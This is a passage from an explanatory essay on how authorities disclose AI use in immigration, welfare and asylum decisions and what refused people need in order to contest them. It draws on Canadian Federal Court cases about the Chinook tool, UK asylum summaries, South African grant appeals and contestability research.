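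If that is right, telling people only that the authority used AI could discourage them from appealing, because they may assume that the same software will handle the appeal. The authority can prevent this by adding that an official will look at the case again. That promise made little difference to people's preferences in the welfare study by Dong and colleagues, but it could still encourage appeals. Some of those appeals would have no merit, because people who were correctly refused would also like to influence the reviewer.

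### Canada's officer decision notes

Better evidence of what people actually do may come from Canada. Since 29 July 2025, its immigration department has enclosed an officer decision note with most refusals of temporary applications, such as visitor visas, study permits and work permits. It extended the practice to most applications for permanent residence on 26 May 2026, according to the Government of Canada's *Explaining application refusals*. In the note, the officer who made the final decision explains why they refused the application. The department may remove parts to protect private or security-related information.

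This change could serve as a natural experiment, in which events outside researchers' control create groups they can compare. Researchers could compare the share of refused applicants who went to the Federal Court before and after July 2025, though that share could also have changed because of new immigration rules, a different mix of applicants, or a change in how strictly officers decide.

The staggered start allows a better comparison. Between July 2025 and May 2026, people refused permanent residence didn't get the notes, so a general rise in court cases should have affected them as well. People who applied through the department's new online portal may be an even closer comparison group. *Refused applicants will now get more transparency from IRCC* (Moosapeta, 2025), an immigration news article, reported that they were not getting the notes at first. They could have applied for the same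 kinds of permit as people who did get the notes, although they may have differed in other ways.

Even a good comparison would not show the full effect of giving reasons, because refused applicants could already request the department's internal file notes for $5. Moosapeta describes these notes as the most detailed information available to applicants. The department generally has 30 days to answer, and applicants abroad need a representative in Canada. People with lawyers probably often requested the file notes already, so the new note mainly saves them time. People without lawyers learn more from it but are probably less likely to go to court.

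Court cases are also a narrow measure. The Federal Court must give permission, known as leave, before it reviews a decision. Rather than go to court, a refused student might use the note to find out which document was missing and apply again. Another might see that the officer was right and give up. The notes would have helped both students, but neither would appear in the court figures.

The notes don't give applicants everything, either. When people go to court, the Government of Canada tells them to state that they have not received the reasons for the refusal, even if they have received a note. The Court can then request the complete reasons and check whether the department removed anything. The notes are also better evidence about the effect of disclosing reasons than about the effect of disclosing AI use, although at least one Canadian refusal has disclosed the use of generative AI.

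### Which refusals do people appeal?

If appeals rose after disclosure began, the authority might think people were filing pointless disputes, while a charity might think they were finally using their rights. The number of appeals alone can't show which is right, because it doesn't separate well-founded appeals, meaning those against wrong decisions, from the rest.

In this invented example, an authority refuses 1,000 claims, 200 of them wrongly. If the refusal letter doesn't mention AI, 10% of the wrongly refused and 5% of the rightly refused appeal. Adding a label stating only whether AI was used makes both groups more suspicious and raises both rates by half. A more detailed letter helps people find errors, so it raises only the rate among the wrongly refused, to 25%.

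| Letter | Appeals by the 200 wrongly refused | Appeals by the 800 rightly refused | All appeals | Share well founded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent | 20 | 40 | 60 | 33% |
| Binary label | 30 | 60 | 90 | 33% |
| More detail | 50 | 40 | 90 | 56% |

The label and the detailed letter each produce 90 appeals, including 30 extra ones. Only 10 of the extra appeals concern real errors with the label, compared with all 30 with the detailed letter. Even with the detailed letter, 150 wrongly refused people don't appeal.

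A useful letter could even reduce the total number of appeals. If the detail also convinced most people who were rightly refused that the decision was correct, and their appeal rate fell to 1%, there would be 58 appeals, two fewer than with the silent letter. Of these, 50 would challenge wrong refusals, compared with 20 with the silent letter.

The share of appeals that are well founded can also mislead. Suppose an intimidating letter cuts the appeal rate to 5% among people wrongly refused and 1% among people rightly refused. Only 18 people would appeal, 10 of them (56%) with good grounds. That share is the same as with the detailed letter, but 190 people would be left with wrong refusals instead of 150. A high success rate may only mean that appealing is so daunting that few people try unless they are certain or have good advice.

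These numbers depend on the assumption that a label affects both groups equally. This is plausible, since a label contains nothing about the person's own case, but it isn't proven. The RAND benefits scenario described only a claimant who was entitled to the money, so it can't show how people whose refusals were correct would react. Someone who already knows of a fact that contradicts the refusal may respond more strongly to a label than someone who doesn't. If so, a label would work better than the table shows.

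### What a trial should measure

A trial should therefore measure how many wrongly refused claimants and how many rightly refused claimants appeal after receiving each version of the letter. The authority could randomly assign refused claimants to receive a letter that doesn't mention AI, one that says only whether AI was used, one with role-specific disclosure, or one with case-level disclosure. All the letters would give the same kind of reasons for the refusal.

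The difficult part is finding out which refusals were wrong. Appeal results can't show this, because they don't cover people who never appealed. A successful appeal may also rest on new evidence that the first official couldn't have seen. Once the appeal deadline has passed, experienced officials should decide a random sample of the refused claims again from the original files. They shouldn't know which letter each person received or whether they appealed. They also need to read the full records, since a reviewer who relied on Ellery's two-page summary would probably refuse her again.

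Suppose a fifth of refusals are wrong, and one version of the letter raises the appeal rate among the wrongly refused from 10% to 25%. For such a trial to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, officials would have to re-examine about 500 refusals for each version. For a rise from 10% to 15%, they would need about 3,400 for each. This is a lot of work, but a large benefits office could do it, and would also learn how often its refusals are wrong.

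The authority would also find people it had wrongly refused who never appealed. It should correct those decisions and pay what it owes without requiring an appeal. If waiting until the appeal deadline would leave people without money for food or rent, the authority should check their cases sooner, even if this makes the results harder to interpret.

The trial should count requests for correction and new applications as well as appeals, because they may solve the problem faster than an appeal. It should also record what people wrote in their appeals. An appeal from Ellery against a decision "by a computer" would count as well founded, but one that cited page 143 would be much more likely to lead to a quick correction.

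## What happened when authorities disclosed AI's role, or did not?

Until an authority runs a trial like that, individual cases are the best guide to how disclosure affects real people. Cases that reach a newspaper or a court are unusual because somebody noticed a problem and had the means to pursue it, so they can show how a disclosure helps or fails someone, but not how often each happens.

### Another person's job

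In late February 2026, Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) refused Kémy Adé permanent residence. Adé is a French health scientist with a doctorate in the immunology of ageing, and was working as a researcher and guest teacher at McMaster University in Ontario. According to Powell's *When AI gets it wrong* (2026), a Canadian lawyer's newspaper column, IRCC said her job duties did not match the work experience she claimed. But the duties in the refusal letter, such as wiring control circuits and building robot panels, belonged to a different occupation. Adé had never performed them or mentioned them in her application.

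The letter ended with a disclaimer about generative AI. The Toronto Star, which broke the story, believed this was the first time IRCC had acknowledged using it in an immigration refusal. *Canada's Immigration Rejected Applicant Based On AI-Invented Job Duties*, a forum post by haroldbasset, quotes the newspaper's account, which said that AI had supported the processing of the application, that an officer had verified all the generated content, and that AI had neither made nor recommended the decision.

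Adé's lawyer, Luka Vukelic, concluded that the AI had made up the job description. Peoples Gazette's news report *Canada rejects Nigerian’s permanent residence application* (2026), whose headline gets Adé's nationality wrong, quotes him as saying, "I would love to see what the officer saw." IRCC replied that a human officer had made the decision and that generative AI had played no role. Vukelic asked the department to reconsider, and it reopened the file. Neither report gives the final result.

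Vukelic's explanation is plausible, but IRCC has not confirmed it. A list of duties from an unrelated trade seems at least as likely to have come from another applicant's file as to have been invented. If the AI wrote the list, the officer's check missed an obvious error. If the officer copied it from the wrong file, the AI may have worked perfectly, and the statement about verification may be true. Adé needs the same correction either way, but IRCC should recheck other files that went through the tool if the AI made the error, and other files the officer handled if the officer made it.

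The list of duties helped Adé most. She could see that it was wrong, and would have seen this just as easily without the mention of AI. If the officer had written only that her duties didn't match, with the same disclaimer underneath, she would have had to guess at the problem and might have spent weeks getting a more detailed reference from her employer. But the disclaimer made her case news, so IRCC had to answer questions about it in public. That may have pushed the department to reopen the file, though none of the reports shows that it did.

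The disclaimer's main defect was that it didn't identify the generated content. IRCC could have written something like this invented version:

> An AI tool listed your job duties from your employer's letter. The list is enclosed. An officer compared it with the employer's letter.

The enclosed list would have shown Vukelic where the mistake was made, without his having to ask to see what the officer saw. If it described a scientist, the officer made the mistake later. If it described an electrician, the tool was wrong, and the comparison was either careless or never happened.

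### Processing or deciding?

The disclaimer was surprising partly because of what IRCC had told Parliament. IRCC's *Question Period Note* (2024), a September briefing to help the minister answer questions there, states that the department did not allow generative AI "in support of decision-making on client applications". At the time, IRCC was exploring it for research and policy work. Two months later, in a written answer published by openparliament.ca (2024), the government denied using any "external" generative AI tools to support decisions, which did not rule out tools that IRCC ran itself.

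IRCC's *Question Period Note* of 12 February 2026 repeats the ban but lists "creating summaries" among the department's uses of generative AI. It also reports the launch of an internal chatbot that helps employees write, edit, summarise and analyse. IRCC's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, published the same month, mentions internal guidelines for generative AI in application processing. Adé's refusal came within about two weeks after the note.

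These statements can all be true only if AI can help process an application without supporting the decision. IRCC holds that it can, and the strategy classes triaging applications, creating summaries and producing documents as administrative tasks that are "not part of the decision-making process". But the Treasury Board, which writes the department's rules, seems to disagree. The guide to its directive counts a summary shown to the deciding officer as partial automation.

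Whether the directive applied to Adé's case depends on what the tool did. If it summarised her file for the officer, the directive would appear to apply, and a refusal of permanent residence is hardly among the least serious decisions. Her explanation should then have included the tool's role and its output, but the disclaimer, as reported, contained neither in any useful form. If the tool only drafted the letter after the officer had decided, the guide would probably treat it as exempt. That would be worse for Adé in one respect, because the false duties might not have been the officer's reason, and she could disprove them without addressing the real one.

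In the strategy, IRCC also makes three promises relevant to her case: to identify AI-generated output as coming from a specific system, to validate it rigorously against reliable sources, and to give people clear ways to challenge results. A general disclaimer at the bottom of a letter does not identify the specific system. An adviser would not have found the tool in IRCC's *Uses of technology across the department* either, because this undated public list of its processing tools includes no generative AI.

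After the Star's report, IRCC still maintained that officers may not use generative AI when deciding an application, according to New Canadian Media's *Canada says a human always decides your visa*. The department may believe this, but a statement that AI neither made nor recommended a decision doesn't rule out that AI supplied the facts, which is how a tool would most likely have caused an error like the one in Adé's letter.

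### Chinook in the Federal Court

Applicants have been arguing in court for several years about an older IRCC tool called Chinook, which collects information about an applicant from the department's case management system and displays it in a spreadsheet. *Reviewing the Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a post on the legal blog Administrative Law Matters, describes one part of Chinook that sorts details such as age and marital status into columns, and another that offers officers ready-made reasons for refusal, which they can adapt to the case. IRCC's *Chinook Development and Implementation in Decision-Making* (2024) reports an efficiency gain of 18% to 30%.

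IRCC maintains that Chinook is not AI, but a judge in Federal Court (2023) described a refusal that went through Chinook as having "input assembled by artificial intelligence". Whether a yes-or-no label would have marked that refusal as involving AI depends on whose definition the department used. Under either definition, the department could accurately have said that a spreadsheet showed the officer extracts from the application and suggested standard reasons.

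The applicant in that case, Majid Haghshenas, wanted a work permit to start a business installing lifts and escalators. According to the refusal letter, the officer was not satisfied that he would leave Canada at the end of his stay, given the purpose of his visit. The officer's notes were much more specific. The business plan projected first-year profits of over $540,000 without evidence of any clients, and it included rent for an office but not for a warehouse.

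Haghshenas argued that the decision was unfair because AI had helped to produce it. Justice Brown rejected this argument because a visa officer had made the decision, and the Court had to judge whether it was reasonable, regardless of any use of AI. "To hold otherwise would elevate process over substance," he wrote. He also held that IRCC had no duty to send the officer's notes with the letter, because applicants can ask for the file.

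Haghshenas's argument about the use of software failed, but the notes at least contained points he could try to answer, such as the missing warehouse. The judge's approach makes sense when the mistake is in the decision itself, but it works less well when software leaves something out, because the reasons can still look sound. A court would find nothing illogical in Ruth Ellery's refusal until somebody produced page 143.

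*Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making* (Karas and Asadi, 2026) reviews the cases that followed. In *Raja* (2023), the applicant argued that Chinook let officers extract information and generate notes too quickly to assess a file fairly. The Court wanted evidence that the tool had caused the officer to overlook something important, and there was none. Applicants did better when they challenged the officer's reasons rather than the use of Chinook in general. In *Safarian* (2023), the officer's notes consisted largely of standard phrases that seemed to come from Chinook. The Court accepted that standard phrases can be adequate, but set the refusal aside because these were illogical. In *Khosravi* (2023), the officer had not properly considered a student's detailed study plan. The judge did not find that Chinook had caused this, but warned that a decision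 may be unreasonable if a tool gives the officer a truncated view of the application.

*Mehrara* (2024) is the most instructive case for disclosure. The officer's reasons stated that the file had been "processed with the assistance of Chinook 3+", which told the applicants only that a tool was used and its name. The applicants, a mature student and family, reasonably wanted to know what that meant. They asked for the officer's working notes, the spreadsheet and any risk indicators, which are warnings that an application may need closer checking. Justice Battista decided that the Court didn't need this material. The applicants won solely because the officer had doubted that the study plan made sense without addressing their detailed evidence that it did.

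According to the blog, the government need not give the court further details unless the reasons themselves suggest that officials used AI, or a simpler tool, in a way that casts doubt on the decision. This is discouraging for applicants without such a clear mismatch, because they need some evidence of what the software did before they can get more details. Adé's letter would have been an unusually good starting point, since it contained an admission that AI was involved and an obviously false fact, and most letters contain neither.

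Even an applicant who gets past this hurdle may find that the evidence no longer exists. Justice Battista warned that systematically deleting material generated by Chinook is not best practice and could cause the government difficulty in a later case. In *Mehrara*, the case notes showed that no risk indicator had been flagged, and the officer testified that she didn't know what the indicators were. If an indicator did influence a decision, deleting it would make that influence much harder to prove.

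### A mistake that resembled AI's

A more recent Canadian case shows why knowing that AI was not involved can also be useful. *Adjudicator relied on ‘phantom’ citation to remove refugee status* (Mach, 2026) describes *Horvath v. Canada*, which the Federal Court decided on 3 November. A division of the Immigration and Refugee Board had taken away a man's refugee status because of a harassment conviction in Hungary. To show that harassment was a serious enough crime, the division quoted a Federal Court judgment that doesn't exist.

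Nobody raised AI in court, although generative AI is well known for inventing quotations from judgments and many readers would probably have assumed that a chatbot wrote this one. The man's own lawyer, Peter Ivanyi, doesn't think AI was involved. He suspects that the adjudicator carelessly misread the large volume of case law the government had supplied. The Board directs its members not to use AI when writing decisions.

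Justice Grant found it "completely unclear" where the quotation came from but still sent the case back. The lawyer didn't need to know the cause, because the quotation was in the decision and anyone could search for it. But if people increasingly suspect AI behind any strange error, a reliable statement that no AI was used could save them a pointless argument. A general instruction to staff not to use AI is only weak evidence that none was used, as IRCC's experience with its own ban suggests.

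### Guessing about triage

The notes occasionally show that Chinook was used. IRCC also uses automated systems to sort visa applications before an officer opens them, but lawyers told New Canadian Media that applicants rarely learn what happened at this stage. One of the lawyers, Yameena Ansari, said the records applicants can obtain contain no simple notation showing whether automated triage played a role. There is also no formal way to challenge how a system classified an application.

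Another of the lawyers, Zeynab Ziaie Moayyed, has seen wording about risk indicators only a handful of times in thousands of files, perhaps because the indicators rarely affect decisions or because officers rarely record them. Moayyed fears that an officer who sees a high-risk flag will look for reasons to refuse. Moayyed also cites internal figures suggesting that officers spend under two minutes on each temporary residence application, which is too little time to read much of a file, let alone verify a summary of it.

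Applicants turn to each other to work out what they haven't been told. In a study the article describes, University of Toronto researchers compared IRCC's published impact assessment of its visa triage system with thousands of posts on Canadian immigration forums. They found people using each other's results to guess how much money they needed in the bank or whether they had to own property. Some of these guesses may be right, but someone who wrongly concludes that they were refused over money may save up and apply again without fixing the original problem.

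IRCC responds that it publishes its impact assessments and a register of its AI systems, and gives refused applicants written reasons. This is more than many authorities do, but only the written reasons concern the applicant's own case.

### Asylum summaries in the UK

The Home Office uses two tools to summarise asylum interviews and country notes. Much like IRCC with its summaries, it treats the tools as aids that don't replace any part of the decision. Open Rights Group found that asylum claimants aren't told about the tools, whereas Adé received at least a vague disclosure.

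This would matter less if the interview summaries were reliable, but specialists failed 9% of them in the pilot and, by Illingworth's account, 22% of a sample of 203 after the rollout. If the sample was random, the failure rate for all summaries is probably between about 17% and 28%. The tool has not necessarily got worse, because the specialists may have been marking more strictly. But they checked every summary in the pilot, whereas checking only a sample leaves caseworkers to catch the errors in the rest.

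Claimants can catch some kinds of error without being told that AI was used. Suppose a woman told her interviewer she was arrested in 2016, but the summary gives the year as 2019. An official might then write in the refusal letter that she contradicted her written statement. She can compare the letter with the interview transcript and point out the mistake, much as Adé did with the list of duties.

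Suppose that she described two arrests and the summary includes only one. The caseworker might then conclude in the letter that the police had shown no continuing interest in her. This looks like a judgement about her evidence, so her lawyer, like Ellery, might look for stronger evidence when citing the page where she described the second arrest would be enough. A line stating that the caseworker had worked from an AI summary would give the lawyer a reason to ask what the summary contained.

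Errors in the summaries of country notes should be easier to find than errors in interview summaries, because the Home Office publishes most of the notes. If a summary leaves out an exception, for example that a region is unsafe for a particular minority, a lawyer can look it up, provided the refusal letter cites the note the caseworker relied on. The original interview records are not public, and even a claimant whose interview summary failed the specialists' check would not learn this from the letter.

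### A judge's postscript

In 2025, Judge Christopher McNall of the UK's First-tier Tribunal explained how he had used AI in deciding *Evans v HMRC*, a dispute between some taxpayers and the tax authority over the disclosure of documents. At the end of the decision, he wrote that he had used Microsoft's Copilot Chat, which the judiciary makes available to judges, to summarise documents. He said he had treated the summaries as a first draft and satisfied himself that they were accurate, and that he had not used the tool for legal research.

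This is role-specific disclosure with some account of the human check. As in Adé's letter, the reader has to take the check on trust, because the judge did not attach the summaries. But the parties were much better placed to test it, because they had written the arguments and the decision set out at length what the judge took them to be. If the AI had dropped a point, the side that made it would probably have noticed.

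McNall also explained that the case suited the tool because he was deciding a procedural question on paper, without a hearing, and did not have to judge whether anyone was telling the truth. An asylum decision, by contrast, often depends on whether the official believes what the claimant says in an interview, and small details can settle that. The case shows that a decision-maker can describe an AI tool's task, its limits and the human check in a few paragraphs, even when no rule requires it, but not that a short postscript would be enough for every official decision.

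### An appeal without new evidence

In South Africa, the problem was what people could do after being refused a grant. The Social Relief of Distress grant pays a small monthly sum, 370 rand at the time of the court case, to adults with almost no income. The social security agency automatically checks applicants against government databases and their bank accounts. This is data matching rather than generative AI, but it can produce the same kind of factual error. A database may be out of date, and a deposit may be a loan from a relative or money held for a neighbour.

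Refused applicants usually saw a short status message, for example that the agency had identified another source of income. This gave them a reason and some indication of the check behind it, but not the deposit or record responsible. Adé's letter gave more detail than this about her supposed duties.

Two campaigning organisations challenged the rules. In *Institute for Economic Justice v Minister of Social Development*, the High Court in Pretoria ruled in January 2025 that several of the rules were unlawful. It objected to accepting applications only online, which shut out people without a phone or data, and to counting almost any money a person received as income. It also objected to barring applicants from submitting new evidence on appeal. The government sought leave to appeal, but the practical problem with the grant's own appeal process doesn't depend on the courts' final decision.

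An appeal limited to the original information can correct a mistake in applying the rules, but not a mistake in the data. Better disclosure would not have changed this. If the agency had told a woman that it refused her because of a deposit of 700 rand on 4 March, she would have known to send a note from the sister who lent her the money, but the people deciding her appeal could not have considered it.

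## What does a person need to know to contest a decision?

South Africa's grant appeals did not accept new evidence. Where a review or appeal does, what a person needs to know depends on what they are trying to show. Someone who thinks a record is wrong needs to see it, and someone who suspects discrimination needs figures about other people.

A person can contest a decision without proving their whole case from the decision letter. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, distinguish between evidence that gets a decision reviewed and evidence that gets it overturned. A review requires only a serious possibility of error. Ruth Ellery could show this by pointing out that the AI summary of her medical records omits her multiple sclerosis. Whether she then gets the benefit depends on how the reviewer assesses the neurologist's letter on page 143.

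### Working back from the ground of challenge

Legal labels vary between countries, but most challenges to official decisions claim that the authority got a fact wrong, ignored relevant evidence, relied on something irrelevant, misapplied the rule, discriminated, gave inadequate reasons, didn't let the person respond, or never really made the decision itself. Conticelli (2026), in *Administrative Decisions Affecting Individuals*, compares an automated welfare decision with a partly automated licensing decision and argues that algorithms may erode protections, in particular the right to be heard, adequate reasons and meaningful human oversight.

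For each AI task, the table gives a typical failure, the complaint it would support, and the information a person would need to make that complaint.

| What the AI did | Typical failure | Ground of challenge | What to disclose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetched or matched data | A record is wrong, out of date or about someone else | Mistake of fact | The data, their source and their date |
| Summarised the file | The summary omits or changes a fact | Relevant evidence ignored | The summary, and which documents the official read |
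| Scored the applicant | A factor is wrong, irrelevant or misleading in this case | Mistake of fact, or irrelevant factor | The score, the threshold, and the main factors with their values |
| Flagged people for checks | The tool wrongly flags one group more often | Discrimination | Error rates by group |
| Recommended a result | The official signed it without considering the case | No real decision by the official | Evidence of what the official considered |
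| Drafted the letter | The letter gives a reason the official never had | Inadequate reasons | The official's own notes |
| Decided alone | The software misapplies the rule | Error of law | The rule as the software applied it, and the facts it used |

Kémy Adé's lawyer had trouble knowing what to ask for because the false job duties in her refusal could belong in any of several rows. The main practical use of role-specific disclosure is to help applicants work out what to request. An applicant told that "An AI tool summarised your records" wouldn't learn of a mistake, but would know to ask for the summary rather than a score.

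Wrong data are the easiest failure to expose. Huang and Grote imagine a woman, Aisha, whose bank refuses her a mortgage because its automated system overstates her debts relative to her income. A long account of how the system works might never reveal the error. If the bank shows her the figures it holds, she can correct them and the bank can run the application again. Huang and Grote slightly overstate the case when they write that this "guarantees that any error will be identified", since people overlook things. Aisha also needs to know where the bank got the figures, because an error that stays in the original database may come back with her next application.

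In Ellery's case, the medical records were correct, so she would have found nothing wrong if the authority had asked her to check them. The authority would have had to show her what the tool took from them.

An applicant needs to know the threshold as well as the score. If an applicant has a fraud score of 64, correcting one factor might change the result if the authority investigates everyone above 60, but probably not if it investigates everyone above 30. The applicant also needs to know the main factors behind the score, because a model can be accurate in general and still wrong about a particular person. In another of Huang and Grote's examples, a hospital's model predicts that Yaojun is at high risk of chronic fatigue because he is vegan, and vegan diets often contain less iron. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave patients with too much iron. He can explain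 why the prediction doesn't fit him only if he learns that it was based on his diet and knows enough medicine to see the connection.

Bias is different because it doesn't show in any one case. Suppose a tool wrongly flags 12 of every 100 honest applicants born abroad but only 4 of every 100 born in the country. A wrongly flagged foreign-born applicant sees only the mistake in their own case. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) conclude that large-scale statistics are probably better than explanations of individual decisions for uncovering systematic bias. An authority can publish such figures once for everybody. They can support a discrimination claim and give a reviewer a reason to look again at an applicant's case, though they don't prove that the tool was wrong about that applicant.

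When an official approves an AI tool's recommendation, the applicant needs to know what else the official considered. Useful evidence includes the documents the official opened and any notes on why they agreed. The share of recommendations that officials accept is weaker evidence, because officials who accept 99 out of 100 may be signing without reading, or the tool may be very good.

Huang and Grote consider only fully automated decisions because human involvement complicates the analysis. An official can misuse a good output or make up for a bad one, so a person contesting an AI-assisted decision has to understand both the output and what the official did with it. That person therefore needs more information than someone contesting a solely automated decision, but is usually entitled to less under the GDPR and the UK's article 22C.

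### The duty to inquire

In English law, a person can also challenge a decision on the ground that the official didn't find out enough before making it, and this could apply to the use of AI tools. The leading case is *Tameside* (1977). A newly elected council wanted to keep its grammar schools, which select their pupils, although the previous council had agreed to replace them. The education secretary ordered the council to carry out the old plan because he doubted there was enough time left to select the pupils, especially as teachers were threatening not to cooperate. Lord Diplock, one of the judges, asked whether the minister had put the right question to himself and taken reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it. The minister had not established whether the council could run a reasonably satisfactory selection without the teachers.

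Huq (2026), in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, argues that this duty extends to the AI itself. If a tool materially influences a decision, the authority should inquire into the tool's suitability and reliability as well as the facts of the case. How much it must inquire would depend on the statute and on how heavily the official relies on the tool. The argument is attractive because it covers decisions with meaningful human involvement, which article 22C leaves out.

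But the courts have limited the duty. In *Plantagenet Alliance* (2014), the High Court held that the choice of inquiries is mainly up to the authority. A claimant can't win merely by showing that more checking would have been sensible. The court will intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought it had enough information. The missing information must also be so central that the decision is irrational without it. In *Balajigari* (2019), which is more helpful to claimants, the Court of Appeal reaffirmed that the wider an authority's discretion, the more important it is for the authority to have the relevant information.

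The legal scholar Paul Craig questions whether this standard is strict enough for AI and suggests closer review where AI puts fundamental rights at risk. Huq thinks the existing test is adequate for AI, because information about a tool's reliability becomes central once an authority relies substantially on the tool. A court could accept Huq's argument without creating a new test, but claimants would still have to meet the existing one, which is demanding.

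Ellery could use the duty in two ways. She could argue that the official should have opened the hospital letters. This is an ordinary *Tameside* argument and a fairly good one, because the missing document might well have changed the result. She could also argue that the authority should not have let officials rely on a tool that left out a relevant diagnosis in 6 of every 100 test files. The authority would reply that officials also read the family doctor's report, and a court might well find that reasonable.

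To make either argument, she needs to know that the official worked from a summary, and for the second she also needs the test results. The authority's duty to inform itself doesn't require it to tell her anything, so the duty is most useful to people who have already received some disclosure.

### How to qualify next time

Much of the research on explaining automated decisions concerns counterfactual explanations, which state what would have had to be different for the person to get another result. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell propose finding the smallest such change, because a person can understand it without knowing how the model works.

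To compare changes in different units, such as euros and years, they suggest dividing each change by how much that factor usually varies between people, and adding up the results:

distance = sum over all factors of |actual value − changed value| ÷ MAD

MAD, the median absolute deviation, is the median of people's distances from the middle value of that factor.

Suppose a residence permit requires 50 points. Applicants get one point for every €1,000 of savings and four for every year they have lived in the country. The authority's records show that an applicant has €20,000 and 5 years of residence, which gives 20 + 20 = 40 points. She would qualify with another €10,000 or another 2.5 years. If the median absolute deviation is €10,000 for savings and 5 years for residence, the change in savings has a distance of 1 and the change in residence a distance of 0.5. The change in residence is smaller,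 so the authority tells her that she would have got the permit if she had lived in the country for 7.5 years.

If the record is right, she knows to apply again in two and a half years. But if she has lived there for eight years, she sees at once that the record is wrong and the refusal should be reversed.

An authority that measured distance differently might instead have told her that she needed €30,000 in savings. That would have been just as true, but she would probably have started saving and never discovered the mistake about her residence.

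Huang and Grote use the term "recourse" for information about how to get a better result in future. Recourse assumes that the decision was right and that the applicant must change, whereas a person who contests a decision suspects that the authority made a mistake. The two often require different facts. Nobody can act on the counterfactual "if you had been white, you would have been offered an interview", but it is powerful evidence of discrimination. An authority that wants to avoid challenges could give a counterfactual about savings instead of one about race, and both could be accurate. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell warn that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged is no evidence that race didn't matter.

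Giving people every relevant counterfactual is impractical. If there are three characteristics that the authority should not have used, and each has one alternative value, there are seven combinations to test. With ten, there are 1,023. Huang and Grote suggest letting people ask a limited number of their own "what if" questions, with a case worker to help choose them. Unlimited questions could let someone reconstruct the model or infer sensitive information. Huang and Grote admit that the help would be expensive and that some people could use what they learn to game the system.

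This would do little for Ellery, since an official decided her claim and there is no model to query. The official could write that the authority would have allowed the claim if her records had shown a condition that causes severe fatigue. But the original letter said almost the same thing, and she still wouldn't know whether anyone had read page 143.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the EU's Court of Justice accepted that a counterfactual could be an adequate explanation. But as *Going Beyond "Computer Says No"* points out, the Court left open what counts as "meaningful" information. A counterfactual can be meaningful to someone planning a new application without helping them find an error in the old one.

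### What people ask for

There is little research on what refused applicants themselves want to know. *Conceptualising Contestability* (Lyons et al., 2021) analysed 65 submissions to an Australian government consultation on AI ethics. Together, the submissions describe a sequence in which a person has to learn that there has been a decision and that they can contest it, get enough of an explanation to judge whether to do so, find a clear route to a review, and receive the new result. Many submissions called explanations necessary, but few described what an explanation should contain. Most submissions came from academics and companies, so they show what institutions think affected people need. *Designing for Contestation* (2021) left for future research the question of what information people need.

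In *Information That Matters*, Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2024) explored what people need to know by interviewing 24 people in Austria who knew little about AI. Half discussed an algorithm designed to predict jobseekers' chances of finding work, and the other half discussed a health wristband for older people. The participants included jobseekers, employment counsellors, retired people and care workers. Each had 30 minutes to question a researcher before voting on whether to adopt the system.

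Participants asked 388 questions, of which 187 concerned the system's technical side, such as its features, errors and limits. That share probably overstates their interest in technical detail, because many of the technical questions came up only after the researchers had handed out a list of sample questions drawn from AI developers and designers. In the jobseeker case, people did ask without prompting which personal characteristics the algorithm used. Some wanted to know how it would treat their own case, and one asked whether there was a right of appeal.

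Getting more answers didn't reliably make people feel better informed. Four participants said they understood the system better afterwards, while six said they understood it less well, perhaps because they had discovered how much they didn't know. Several sensed that something was missing but couldn't say what, which is a problem for any system that gives people information only if they ask for it. But the participants were voting on a policy, and someone who has received a refusal letter might find it easier to say what is missing.

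*Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability* (Yurrita, Verma and colleagues, 2025) is the closest study to a real challenge. The researchers interviewed 21 people who had rented out their homes, asking them about Amsterdam's proposed holiday-rental system. Participants saw a fictional warning letter that mentioned a possible fine of up to €21,750, disclosed the use of AI and referred them to a public register. They then saw a sheet that summarised the register entry and listed factors that had raised their risk score, such as "street code +3.87".

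All 21 participants wanted to know first why the system had flagged them, and the list of factors didn't tell them. One complained that a probability "could be based on a thousand things" and asked what they had missed. People wanted to work out whether they had broken a rule, whether the city had overlooked their licence, or whether it wrongly believed they had rented out the property at all. Some began to question the AI itself only in the last situation, because it is hard to prove that something never happened.

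What else people needed to know depended on how much they already knew about AI. Those who knew little mostly had no interest in how it worked, because they couldn't see how to use the information. People with moderate knowledge also wanted to know about the data, so they could raise questions about privacy and bias. Only those with experience of AI fairness wanted details of the model and its development, which they could use to challenge specific design choices.

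The sample was small and unusually well qualified, with five computer scientists, four engineers and four people with a legal background. Fewer benefit claimants could probably use technical details. The finding that everyone put the reason for their own case first is therefore more likely to apply to claimants than the interest some showed in the model.

### Advisers, language, deadlines and cost

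Even the right information may not be enough to contest a decision. For *Understanding Contestability on the Margins* (2024), Karusala, Upadhyay and colleagues spoke to 29 people in the Chennai area of India about applications for land deeds, and to 15 in the Boston area about affordable housing. The participants included applicants, officials, lawyers and charity workers. Neither place used algorithms for these decisions, so the study shows the obstacles that exist before AI adds any.

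One woman near Boston successfully appealed after the housing authority denied her priority status, though she told the researchers, "I still don't understand actually why we were denied." Her case manager had understood the refusal and guided her through the appeal. The person who needs the details may therefore be the adviser, and an authority that writes only for the applicant could leave them out.

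Advisers also know which facts matter legally. A lawyer told the researchers that tenants facing the loss of their housing might just apologise and promise it won't happen again. The lawyer would instead explain that the tenant was in treatment for anxiety and depression, and that a new assessment and changes to medication should prevent further problems. The tenant may have known all this without realising it was a defence.

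Deadlines and language barriers also made decisions harder to contest. Applicants near Boston generally had 10 days to respond to the housing authority. One staff member waited a few extra days before sending refusals to people in homeless shelters, and used Google Translate for applicants she happened to know didn't speak English. This was kind, but it depended on who handled the file. Even a precise description of the AI's role doesn't help someone who can't read the letter or receives it after the deadline.

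In India, applicants lost pay when they travelled to government offices, and they had to pay for copies of their documents. In both places, some people were afraid to complain. The woman who won her appeal had the information and experience to appeal again, but said she wouldn't because, as an immigrant, she didn't want to bother anyone.

Australia's "robodebt" system shows the limits of relying on individuals to challenge decisions. For four years, the government matched welfare payments against tax returns to raise debts automatically, and sent letters pressing people to prove that they didn't owe the money. Some went to a tribunal and won, but each win corrected only one person's debt and gave other recipients no reason to doubt theirs. Lyons and colleagues recount that the system stayed in use and many people never contested their debts. The government conceded that the system was unlawful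 only after a class action.

### Finding the missing diagnosis

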